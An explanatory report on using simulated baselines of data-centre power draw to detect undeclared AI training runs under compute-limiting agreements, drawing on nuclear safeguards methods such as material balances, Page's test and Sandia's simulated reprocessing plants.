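# Simulation baselines for detecting covert large-scale computing

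## What a baseline of normal operation is meant to reveal

A simulation baseline is a model, or a set of recordings, of how a facility behaves in normal operation. Inspectors compare it with their on-site measurements and look more closely wherever the two differ. Nuclear inspectors have long used such models to monitor plants that handle uranium and plutonium. Since mid-2026, researchers have tried the same idea on data centres to test whether readings of electric power and hardware activity can reveal undeclared training of an AI model.

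The setting is an agreement, either between states or between a government and the companies on its territory, that limits large training runs. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The data centre's operator declares its work to an outside verifier, for example that all its chips answer questions for chatbot users. The verifier does not trust the declaration, and it cannot read the code on the machines because code, training data and parameters are the operator's most valuable secrets and, between rival states, may also be state secrets. The verifier must therefore rely on measurements from outside. Electric power is an obvious candidate because every chip needs it to compute and a meter on the supply reveals little about the data.

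Governments have begun to set legal thresholds for training compute without a way to check whether developers exceed them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that developers report those figures themselves and no independent technical check exists. Laboratories also have a reason to want such a check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even well-meaning developers face competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that states may refuse to hold back unless they can confirm that their rivals do too.

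### From chip logs to outside measurements

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal in which the built-in software of each AI chip would save, at random moments, a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory, along with a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate states. The verifier would re-run parts of the recorded training on a computer that both sides trust, to check that it leads to the saved parameters. Governments would also track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

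Under this scheme, the verifier need not inspect many chips, because a large run occupies thousands of them for a long time and one incriminating copy is enough. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 1.3 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end.

Shavit acknowledged a gap in the logging scheme. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work that an agreement would exempt, and there was no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip was training a neural network or doing something else. Until someone found one, some chips would have to stay outside the scheme, and its guarantee would cover only the chips the operator chose to submit. A baseline of normal operation is one attempt to tell these uses apart. It also avoids a second problem, which is that the logging software runs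 on hardware held by the party under suspicion.

Baker and colleagues later gave such outside measurements a place in a larger scheme. They split the verifier's task into four claims to check:

- the operator did the declared work as described;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- declared clusters of chips do no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared;
- no large undeclared clusters exist.

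In this proposal, "large" means thousands of high-end AI chips used over several months. The proposal offers six largely independent ways to check these claims, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes. One of the six is the use of sensors that record power or other physical quantities.

### Hidden work and hidden sites

The third and fourth claims correspond to two different cases of covert computing. In one, an operator trains a model inside a data centre it has declared, with the training hidden behind its declared work or run alongside it. The verifier has what it needs to build a baseline in this case, because it knows the building, can meter the power supply, and can work out from the declaration what the meter should show.

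An undeclared site offers none of them, and the verifier has to find it before comparing anything. Power use is a poor guide for finding it. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a cluster of 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity above 10 megawatts, so one more load of this size would hardly stand out. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, and Baker and colleagues also rely on records of who holds which chips, backed by inspections.

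Someone who wants to break the agreement will pick whichever route is easier. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is about as good as the weakest of the four checks. They add that small amounts of hidden work inside and outside declared buildings could add up to a large violation. Even a perfect baseline for every declared data centre would therefore not detect the work done elsewhere.

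### How training shows in the power supply

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to find how a small change to each parameter would alter the error. These numbers make up the gradient. A large run divides each batch among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, so each group computes a different gradient. The groups have to exchange and average their gradients before they can update the parameters and start on the next batch.

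The chips do arithmetic at full speed during the two passes, and much of that arithmetic stops during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the result as a high-power phase followed by a low-power phase, about once a second. In its model of training, the high phase takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and in the low phase the computing load draws about 30% less power than at its peak.

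The iteration cadence is the rate at which the cycle repeats. "About once a second" is a rough figure, since the cadence depends on model size, batch size and hardware. Kimpson and colleagues simulate main training runs at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. Scher and Thiergart put one step of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at 6.2 seconds, or about 0.16 cycles a second, well below that range.

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy and draws a short burst of high power. In decode, they generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode speed depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory than on how fast it can calculate, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the power is lower. A server handles many requests together, adding new ones and dropping finished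 ones at every step, so the work per step keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model decode as power fluctuations spread over a broad range of frequencies, with prefill bursts arriving at random. They had to construct this part of their model themselves and choose the size of the fluctuations, so it is less certain than the training part.

Training also moves far more data between groups of chips than inference does. At 16 bits for each of its 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B has a gradient of about 810 gigabytes, which every group of 128 chips must send and receive at each training step. Over a 6.2-second step, that is about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. During inference, the same group would take in about 85 kilobytes of text a second by Scher and Thiergart's deliberately high estimate, or about 1.5 million times less. They estimate that methods for training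 across distant sites might cut the gradient traffic ten-thousandfold, which would still leave it about 150 times greater than the text traffic. They would therefore physically limit the connections between groups of chips as well as monitor them.

This activity should be visible outside the building's computers because it changes how much power they draw. A chip uses power for arithmetic, for moving data, and through leakage, which continues whatever the chip is doing. When the arithmetic pauses, the chip's draw falls almost at once. One chip's dip would be too small to notice among thousands, but in a synchronous run no group of chips can continue until the slowest has finished, so the dips coincide and add up. If 100 groups each swing by 1 kilowatt in step, the total swings by 100 kilowatts. If the groups serve unrelated requests instead, their swings mostly cancel, and the typical fluctuation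 of the total is only about 10 kilowatts, because it grows with the square root of the number of groups.

Power supplies and wiring smooth out the fastest changes in power draw before they reach a facility meter, which measures the supply to a rack, a hall or the whole site. A cycle that lasts a second is slow enough to show up on the meter. Kimpson and colleagues note that data-centre and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem. They also caution that other machinery with a similar rhythm would produce much the same readings.

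### A test between two hypotheses

Real measurements are noisy and legitimate work varies, so the verifier has to decide how large a departure from the baseline is too large. Kimpson and colleagues treat this as a choice between the null hypothesis, H₀, that the facility is running its declared work, and the alternative, H₁, that it is running training instead of the declared inference.

A detector divides the measurements into windows of a few seconds or minutes, scores each one, and flags those that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share it flags of the windows that contain undeclared activity, and the false-alarm rate is the share it flags of the windows that contain none. The invented counts below are for a detector that scores 100 windows of hidden training and 10,000 windows of declared work.

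| Threshold | Training windows flagged | Training windows missed | Declared windows flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% |

Only the detector's threshold changes from row to row. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 avoids 990 false accusations against the operator but causes the detector to miss 39 more windows of training. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better measurement or a better score.

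Both rates depend on what one counts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that scores five-minute windows wrongly flags about three windows a day, and one that scores five-second windows wrongly flags about 173, so some researchers report false alarms per hour instead. A run that lasts for weeks gives the detector thousands of chances, so a detector that misses 40% of windows may still catch nearly every run. However, windows from one run resemble each other, and a disguise that defeats the detector once may well do so again.

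If the verifier knew how probable a window x was under each hypothesis, the choice of score would be settled. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no score achieves a higher detection rate at a given false-alarm rate than the ratio

Λ(x) = p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₀).

Recordings of declared work help a verifier estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely a measurement is under normal operation. They are also enough to set a threshold. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, scores separate recordings of declared work and sets the threshold so that 5% of their windows score above it. The numerator is harder to estimate because it requires a description of hidden training, and the operator decides what that training looks like. A verifier can therefore choose a false-alarm rate in advance if the recordings are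 honest and complete, but any detection rate it reports holds only for the kinds of hiding that someone has tried.

Figures for either rate are recent. In April 2026, Ansari judged power metering ready for coarse detection of AI computing but knew of no published study that gave false-alarm rates for identifying training from its power use. Both Kimpson studies, from October and November 2026, report such rates.

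### Learning the prohibited or recording the permitted

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two designs, which differ in what the verifier collects beforehand. In the default design, the verifier runs permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, labels the measurements, and fits a classifier to tell the two apart. It then applies the classifier to the operator's data centre. Inspectors don't need access to the operator's code. But the data centre may use chips, software and types of model that were missing from the verifier's measurements, and an operator trying to evade detection can run any code on the machines. Scher and Thiergart guess, without experimental evidence, that a disguise that made training about 20% more expensive might defeat simple measures of chip activity. A state could easily afford that.

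In their alternative, inspectors get access to the code for a limited time. They confirm that the chips are doing a particular permitted job, such as inference with one named model on a cluster of 128 chips, and record power and other measurements while it runs. These recordings become the baseline. Afterwards the inspectors only take measurements, and they read the code again if the measurements drift too far from the baseline or if the operator introduces a new kind of work. Kimpson implements this with a one-class model, a detector fitted only to permitted work that flags whatever differs from it.

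The second design makes hidden training harder to disguise, because the training has to resemble one specific declared job. A classifier could miss hidden training that merely looked different from the examples of training it had learned. The verifier also needs no list of possible disguises, and the operator can keep much of its work private. A model should draw power in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity, so the inspectors could make their recordings on harmless requests.

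The main difficulties are access and upkeep. Inspectors who have read a rival state's code are a security risk, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site with restricted contact with home. Inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips. Every major change to the declared work requires another visit. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, nobody knew how much the signature of a single job varies from day to day, or whether the same model would need separate recordings on 16 chips and on 128. They were optimistic because researchers had identified programs on large computers from such measurements, but the users in those studies were not trying to hide anything.

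Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. Their verifier records permitted work on similar chips in its own secure cluster, so inspectors need not record on the operator's machines, but the signatures must carry over from one set of hardware to the other. The verifier then adds up the hours during which the operator's chips showed an expected signature and checks whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues treat sorting work into training and inference only as a supplement, because many conceivable rules would permit some training and forbid the rest, and this sorting doesn't separate permitted training from forbidden training. They suggest that the baseline could also come from calculating a job's expected power pattern from a model of the work and the cluster, which they list as an open research problem.

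## How nuclear safeguards use simulated plants

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors contains plutonium. Reprocessing plants chop the fuel up, dissolve it and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in reactor fuel or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects such plants, has to check that no plutonium goes missing. Its inspectors can count fuel assemblies as they arrive, but once the fuel has dissolved they have to rely on measurements of the material in tanks and pipes.

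The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make an explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, according to Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021) in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*. The agency aims to detect the diversion of that much within one month, according to Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2012) in *Modeling and Design of Integrated Safeguards and Security*. Like the verifier of a data centre, the agency cannot simply trust the operator's records. *Process Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, allows for the possibility that the records are false and that the state is helping the operator hide a diversion.

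### The material balance

For each accounting period, inspectors compare what ought to be in the plant with what they find there:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg, ships 690 kg and ends with 502 kg, its MUF is 8 kg. That could be a significant quantity diverted to a weapons programme, or it could be measurement error, because every term in the sum comes from an imperfect instrument.

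Shoman and colleagues use an error model common in safeguards work, in which the measured value equals the true value times (1 + r + s). The random error r changes with every measurement, so it averages out over repeated measurements. The systematic error s, such as a scale reading 0.5% too high, stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it.

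Suppose that all these errors together give the MUF a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In an honest plant the distribution is centred on zero, and if someone has removed an amount L it is centred on L. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm sets the threshold at 1.645σ, which a standard normal variable Z, scaled by σ, exceeds 5% of the time. The probability of detecting the loss is then

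P(L + σZ > 1.645σ) = Φ(L/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that Z is less than z. Only the ratio of the loss to the error matters. With no loss at all, the formula gives back the 5% false-alarm rate. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 times σ. Shoman and Honnold (2022), in *The Power of Priors*, derive the same condition and describe 95% detection with 5% false alarms as a common design goal.

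An assumed plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up one balance a year with an overall error of 1% has a σ of 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg is a tenth of that, so the inspector's chance of an alarm is Φ(−1.545), or about 6%, barely above the 5% chance when nothing is missing. A loss of 80 kg would set off an alarm about 26% of the time, and the chance reaches 95% only at about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. The plant would need to cut its error to about 0.03% to have a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

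Monthly balances are hardly better than a yearly balance at detecting an 8 kg loss within one month if the chance of a false alarm over the year is held at 5%. Less plutonium passes through the plant in each period, so at 1% error on a month's throughput, σ falls to about 6.7 kg and the loss has a 33% chance of detection. But the inspector now runs twelve tests a year. If their errors are independent, a plant where nothing is diverted has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Raising the threshold until that chance is back at 5% cuts the detection probability to about 8%.

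Cipiti and colleagues therefore conclude that accountancy alone cannot meet the detection goals at large reprocessing plants. At Rokkasho in Japan, the most recently built large plant when they wrote, accountancy is one of several safeguards. The operator shuts the plant down once a year and flushes out the equipment so that inspectors can verify the whole inventory. The safeguards also include a monthly interim check, sample analysis every ten days and a system that tracks the solutions from tank to tank.

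### Sandia's simulated plant

Nobody can test a safeguards system on hundreds of real plutonium thefts, so Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, built the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model, which simulates material moving through a plant step by step. *The Integration of Process Monitoring for Safeguards* (Cipiti and Zinaman, 2010) describes an early version. The model runs in Simulink, a program in which the user draws a system as blocks joined by lines. Each block represents a processing step, such as a dissolver or a storage tank, and each line carries 101 numbers: the mass flow of every chemical element from 1 to 99, plus the total flows of liquid and solids. The model also tracks heat and radioactivity. By 2022 it tracked 1,675 isotopes, according to *Modeling and Simulation for Safeguards at Nuclear Waste Reprocessing Facilities* (Taconi, 2022).

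The simulated chemistry is crude by comparison. At each separation step, a fixed fraction of each element goes into one stream and the rest goes into the other. This is a reasonable shortcut for accountancy, because an inspector needs to know how much material is where and when, and the reactions matter only as far as they affect this.

Some blocks simulate instruments. Each one takes the true flow or inventory at its location and adds random and systematic errors, whose sizes the user sets separately for each instrument. The model therefore contains both the true state of the plant and the state as inspectors would measure it. Other blocks remove material. The 2010 version had 27 of these, and the user chose a location, a start and end hour, and the fraction of the flow to divert. The removed material is then also missing from every later step.

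One run is unreliable because random errors can hide a large loss or cause a false alarm, so the user repeats the simulation with fresh errors each time. The share of runs with a diversion that end in an alarm gives the detection probability, and the share of runs without a diversion that do so gives the false-alarm probability.

Cipiti and colleagues used this method to work out how accurate the instruments would need to be in a plant that had not been built. Their simulated plant processed 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year in molten salt. Its largest store of plutonium was the electrorefiner, the vessel in which an electric current separates the metals. They simulated the removal of 8 kg of plutonium over 30 days, or 7.4% of one product stream, and ran each combination of measurement errors 100 times.

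| Error at electrorefiner | Error at both input and output | Share of runs in which the loss was detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The small drop from 62% to 58% is within the noise of 100 runs. Halving the error at the electrorefiner no longer helped, because most of the remaining error came from the input and output. A plant designer could use this result to decide where to spend money on better instruments. The same instruments would do worse in a larger plant, where 8 kg is a smaller share of the flow.

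### Testing a series of balances

A slow diversion may never push any single balance over its threshold, but a run of slightly positive balances would be suspicious. Sequential tests can detect such a run. The sequential test Sandia relies on most is Page's test, which dates from the 1950s and adds up small departures as they come in.

The balances need preparation first because neighbouring ones share a measurement. January's closing inventory is February's opening inventory, so if the instrument reads 2 kg too high that day, January's MUF comes out 2 kg too low and February's 2 kg too high. *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model* (Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr, 2014) uses a standard transformation to remove this dependence. The transformation predicts each balance from the earlier ones, assuming nothing is missing, then subtracts the prediction and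 divides the remainder by its standard deviation. If no material is diverted, the results, x₁, x₂, …, should be independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Page's test starts from S₁ = x₁ and then keeps a running score:

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k, 0), with an alarm when Sₜ > h.

The allowance k lowers the score slightly at every step, so ordinary noise rarely accumulates. The floor at zero prevents an operator from building up credit during a long honest period. For example, with k = 0.5, h = 3.8 and the invented values 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.4, the score starts at 1.2 and rises to 1.6, 2.7, 3.3 and 4.2. The fifth balance triggers the alarm, although none of the values is remarkable alone.

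Detecting a sudden large loss requires different settings. The Sandia model therefore runs two versions of the test at once, one with k = 2.8 and h = 0, which reacts to a single large value, and one with k = 0.5 and h = 3.8 for slow losses. Cipiti and colleagues chose these numbers by simulating plants without diversions, aiming for false-alarm probabilities below 1% and 4% respectively. Small changes in the settings can affect the false-alarm rate considerably. In the 2012 study of the molten-salt plant, Cipiti and colleagues repeatedly simulated 1,000 hours of operation without diversions. With h = 5, raising k from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the share of runs with a false alarm from 14% to 4%.

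No sequential test is best against every loss. If inspectors knew how much an operator would take in each period, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give them the optimal score,

Z = MᵀΣ⁻¹m,

where M lists the losses period by period, m lists the observed MUF values, and Σ describes how large the errors are and how they depend on one another. In practice M is the operator's secret, just as the form of hidden training is in a data centre. A test called GEMUF gets round this by using the observed MUF values as an estimate of M. Shoman, Honnold and colleagues (2025), in *MPACT Safeguards Modeling*, explain that this makes the score noisy, and that averaging neighbouring balances reduces the noise but biases the estimate.

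Cipiti and Shoman (2017), in *Updates to Statistical Tests and New Capabilities*, tried GEMUF, Page's test and several simpler rules on simulated losses of 8 kg. Some losses fell within one 30-day period, while others were spread over two or three periods or split into two episodes. The comparison made them more confident in the paired Page's tests. They also found Page's test hard to explain to people outside the field, which is a drawback because its alarms may lead to questions between governments.

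### Adding the operator's own instruments

Operators run a reprocessing plant using many flow meters, level gauges and scales. These instruments measure how much liquid or solid is moving, but not how much of it is plutonium. Safeguards specialists call the use of such readings process monitoring. It is useful because the instruments are precise. Cipiti and Zinaman simulated them with random and systematic errors of 0.1%, compared with 1% for the plutonium content of the incoming fuel, a figure they considered generous.

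They kept a running balance for each processing unit of what had entered, minus what had left and what was still inside. During the first 50 hours, the software estimated how far systematic error made each balance drift and corrected for it. It then set alarm limits two standard errors above and below the expected value. This is a baseline in the strict sense, learned from the plant's own early operation, and it depends on the operator being honest during those 50 hours.

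Cipiti and Zinaman then simulated four diversions of 8 kg of plutonium each. The last column of the table is based on an assumed steady rate of removal.

| Diversion | Share of flow taken | Duration (hours into run) | Alarm at hour | Plutonium gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, early | 4% | 120 to 160 | 121.7 | about 0.3 kg |
| Fast, late | 4% | 1,860 to 1,900 | 1,875 | about 3 kg |
| Slow, early | 0.1% | 200 to 1,600 | 731.9 | about 3 kg |
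| Slow, late | 0.1% | 2,400 to 3,800 | none | all 8 kg |

In the fast, late case, the conventional plutonium balance did not visibly change until hour 1,960, which was 60 hours after the diversion ended. The running balances of bulk material, which rely on instruments the operator already owns, gave the alarm 85 hours earlier, while more than half of the 8 kg was still in the plant.

The diversion was missed mainly because measurement errors accumulate. A running total takes in a little more error every hour, so the alarm limits have to widen as the run goes on. By hour 2,400 they were wide enough to contain the slow loss. The software had also misjudged the drift in that run. A better correction might have helped, but the plutonium balance showed no change of slope either, and Cipiti and Zinaman concluded that the loss was below the limit of detection. They regarded instrument error as a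 hard limit that is difficult to improve on. They also thought that the slow diversion they did catch might not have set off an alarm at half the rate.

The study reports only one run for each of its four diversions, which is too few to estimate a detection rate, and it reports no false-alarm rate for its alarm limits. The fast diversions stood out so clearly that repeat runs would probably give the same result, but I would not expect that for the slow, early one.

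Balances of bulk material also fail to detect when somebody replaces what they take with an equal mass of something else, because the scales and level gauges show no change. Cipiti and Shoman, in *New Approaches in Process Monitoring for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, looked for such substitutions in simulated gamma radiation, which depends on what the material contains. In one case, the altered product looked no different from ordinary batches because spent fuel varies so much from batch to batch. They could detect the substitution only by comparing the product's radiation with that of the salt it came from.

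### Detectors trained on simulated plants

A plant with dozens of instruments has many possible checks of this kind, and no expert can write down every relation between the instruments. Sandia's researchers therefore used machine learning, training it on data from the simulated plant because real plants release little data and have no recordings of diversions.

Cipiti and Shoman favoured one-class models because they need no examples of diversion. Their candidate, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the normal data that encloses a chosen percentage of the points. That percentage sets the false-alarm rate, and several measurements in a row outside the boundary trigger an alarm. In *Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (2019), they applied it to a reprocessing plant that uses PUREX, the standard acid-based process.

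Shoman and colleagues later built a more elaborate, two-stage version. They first trained neural networks to predict the output of three sections of a simulated PUREX plant. They then used an isolation forest to examine the differences between predicted and measured output. This algorithm splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each point from the rest. Unusual points take fewer splits. The system raised an alarm when a recent window contained at least a set number of unusual points. For training, the team simulated about 100 operating years of 270 days each, with a varying mix of fuel.

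This detector beat Page's test only when it had ample training data, a well-chosen threshold, no disturbances in the plant, and sensors calibrated against one another so that they shared the same bias. With separately calibrated sensors, which is closer to current practice, it did worse than Page's test and performed very poorly on most of the simulated losses. The detector compares readings from different places, so mismatched biases make it much less effective. Its predictions also did not return to their earlier accuracy after a temporary, innocent disturbance, so a plant might need a new baseline after even a minor leak.

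A classifier trained on examples of theft avoids some of these difficulties, but it can fail to detect kinds of theft it wasn't trained on. Shoman and Honnold simulated a uranium enrichment plant with 144 readings an hour and divided the record into 200-hour windows. They trained a neural network on one pattern of loss and tested it on three. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of loss windows it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The network trained on the easiest loss scored 0.99 on that loss but 0.02 and 0.00 on the other two, because it had learned to recognize only one kind of theft at one location.

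The remedy was to train on unrealistic thefts. In one version, random amounts vanished from every monitored location at once, for random lengths of time. The network trained on these scored 0.41, 0.60 and 0.57 on the three realistic losses, none of which had been in its training data. Detection improved, but so did the number of false alarms. On data without any loss, the network's F1 score for recognising normal windows was 0.87, which means it raised false alarms in about 23% of them, compared with almost none for the network trained on the easiest loss. A 23% rate would be unworkable for an inspectorate that had to investigate each window separately.

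More recent work reports progress on unfamiliar losses. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* presents a deep-learning method that compresses sensor records to their main patterns before looking for a loss. In experiments, the method identified losses that were not in its training data and traced them to the first affected instrument along the flow of material.

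Sandia has rebuilt its simulator. *A New Computational Framework for Modeling Facility-Level Safeguards* concedes that the original was slow, poorly documented and hard for outsiders to obtain. By September 2025, Shoman and colleagues had replaced it with three tools. Two are open source: a set of building blocks for modelling plants, and a statistics package that adds measurement errors and runs the tests. The third is a library of finished plant models, which Sandia shares only with collaborators who have a suitable use for it. The library held four models by then, three of them added that year. The models still vary in fidelity, and the one for molten-salt reprocessing follows the published designs only loosely, because its original developers worried that a conceptual design might one day become a real and sensitive plant.

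### What carries over to computing

The most useful practice to borrow from nuclear safeguards is simulating violations that nobody has observed. Researchers can simulate undeclared training in a data centre thousands of times, at different scales and alongside different declared work, to estimate detection and false-alarm rates before any agreement is in force. The enrichment study suggests making the simulated violations more varied than realism requires, then checking how the extra variety affects false alarms.

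A simulation also doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. Shoman and Honnold trained their network on data in which some normal readings, such as temperatures and pressures, had the wrong averages, and it scored about as well as before. The network had barely used those readings. The researchers expected errors in the inferred masses, which it did rely on, to do more damage. Someone modelling a data centre would need to find out which features of the power signal a detector relies on and simulate those accurately.

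Measurement error is also a problem in both kinds of monitoring. Recording for longer does not remove a meter's steady 1% bias, and uncertainty accumulates in a running total of energy just as it does in a running total of plutonium.

Nuclear safeguards can rely on conservation of mass. If plutonium leaves a plant, the plant's material balance is short by the amount removed, whichever way it left. This check does not carry over to computing. Energy is also conserved, but the amount of computation per joule depends on the chip and the work, so a balanced energy account does not establish how much computing took place. Hidden training can also replace declared work and leave the total power draw roughly unchanged, so the verifier has to look at the pattern of the power signal as well as its total.

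Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of being allowed to learn about the plant in detail. At Rokkasho they verify the plant's design and the operator's measurement system, and they analyse samples of the nuclear material. The process also stays much the same for years, while an AI operator may change its models, software and chips several times in that period. The AI operator will also not want to show inspectors its code.

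## Simulating the normal load of an AI data centre

A simulation of a data centre naturally starts with the list of jobs on its chips, where one of a reprocessing plant would follow material from tank to tank. The jobs determine how much power the site draws from one second to the next. Researchers have simulated such loads in two ways. Some write equations for each type of job and fill in the details with random numbers. Others record the power drawn by real jobs on a few machines and add up copies of the recordings to represent a whole site.

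Either method produces many possible power traces, not one "normal" curve. Kimpson and colleagues use equations to simulate a site that keeps to its declaration, generating hundreds of five-minute traces, each with fresh random numbers. The differences among these traces show how much such a site's power use can vary by chance.

### The training cycle

The equations for training come from research on electricity grids. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, asked whether the regular power swings of large training runs could set off oscillations across a grid. They needed a simulated data centre to find out, so they put the cycle of high-power computing and low-power communication into equations. Cycle number i lasts

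Tᵢ = 1 / [f₀(1 + ξᵢ)] seconds.

Here f₀ is the iteration cadence, which the simulation picks once for each run. The jitter ξᵢ is a new random number for every cycle, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In a run at one cycle a second, about two-thirds of the cycles last between 0.91 and 1.11 seconds.

As a fraction of the run's typical high-phase power, the draw is

1 + Δᵢ + ν in the high phase and 1 − δᵢ + ν in the low phase.

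Δᵢ and δᵢ change once per cycle, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Δᵢ averages 0 and δᵢ averages 0.3, so power falls by about 30% when the chips communicate. The last term, ν, is much faster noise within each phase.

Ko and Zhu use the same equations with different numbers for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model to a narrower task with less data.

| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning | Basis for the training value |
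|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (cycles a second) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Grid monitors' reports of oscillations near 1 Hz |
| Jitter in the cadence | 10% | 10% | Measured variation in how busy chips are |
| High phase as share of cycle | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% | Profiling of individual chips |
| Average drop in low phase | 30% | 80% | Published power measurements |

In a run that cycles once a second with a high phase of 0.7 seconds, a chip might draw 850 watts during the high phase. Ignoring the random terms, it would then draw 595 watts for the remaining 0.3 seconds, or about 774 watts on average over the full cycle.

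Kimpson and colleagues adopted this model and added slower changes in speed. Jitter makes individual cycles longer or shorter, but the differences cancel over a few minutes, so the average cadence stays the same. In real runs, an overheating chip or a congested network link can also cut the speed of the whole run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours, because every step waits for the slowest chip. Changes in temperature over a day shift the speed by another 1 to 2%.

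They therefore multiply the cadence by a factor gᵢ that wanders slowly around 1:

gᵢ − 1 = 0.98(gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ.

Each cycle keeps 98% of the previous deviation and adds a small random nudge εᵢ. A slowdown fades over roughly 50 cycles, or just under a minute at one cycle a second. The size of the nudges is adjustable, and for a 1 Hz cadence to typically vary by 0.1 Hz, each nudge has to be about 2%.

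Because of this drift, a verifier's detector set to one fixed frequency would stop detecting an ordinary run once the hardware had warmed up. The baseline for a site with permitted training must therefore allow the frequency of that training to change.

### Inference and the mix of jobs

Ko and Zhu left inference out. They regarded it as intermittent, small in scale and mostly housed at separate sites with lower power, so it could hardly shake a grid. But a verifier who expects a site to run inference needs a model of precisely that load. Kimpson and colleagues had to write their own, in which power as a fraction of its peak is

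B + A[1 + m·u(t)]·b(t) + Σₖ a·s(t − τₖ).

The terms stand for different parts of the work:

- B is the average load of the service. They set it to 0.5, or half of peak power.
- b(t) represents decode as random noise spread over frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz. A sets its typical size at 0.40, or 40% of peak.
- u(t) makes the decode noise grow and shrink over about five seconds, to an extent set by m = 0.4. It represents the uneven load in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network.
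- The sum adds prefill. Each s is a rectangular pulse that lasts 0.1 seconds and raises power by a = 0.15, or 15% of peak. The pulses start at random times τₖ, on average once every 12.5 seconds.

The form of the equation follows published accounts of how inference software schedules requests. The modellers chose amplitudes that make inference noisy, so that training would be harder to pick out. The noise is so strong that the formula gives negative power about a tenth of the time, and the simulation sets those values to zero. Simulated inference fluctuates more than simulated training in the frequency range where training shows up, but training still stands out about ten times more sharply because its fluctuations concentrate at one frequency.

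The model has strong noise but no regular rhythm. Some real inference services may have one, which would make them harder to tell from training, so the model isn't a worst case in every respect.

A data centre usually runs several jobs at once. Ko and Zhu assign 90% of the AI load to one dominant training run, 5% to smaller training runs and 5% to fine-tuning. They call this an educated estimate, informed by the growth of large models and by conversations with data-centre developers. Kimpson and colleagues keep the proportions and divide each 5% among four jobs. At a site whose AI load peaks at 100 megawatts, that means one 90-megawatt job and eight jobs of 1.25 megawatts each.

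Kimpson and colleagues simulate normal operation by replacing the dominant training run with inference and leaving the eight small jobs in place. The baseline therefore still includes some training, whose weak rhythms a detector must tolerate. Simulated inference draws about 50% of peak power on average, compared with 90% for the training it replaces. This gap results largely from the chosen settings. Their detector subtracts the average from these traces before looking for a rhythm.

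Finally, the simulation adds a constant load for equipment that is always on and a small random error in the meter, which normally takes 20 readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the wiring and power supplies pass the swings on to the meter unchanged, which only measurements at a real site could confirm.

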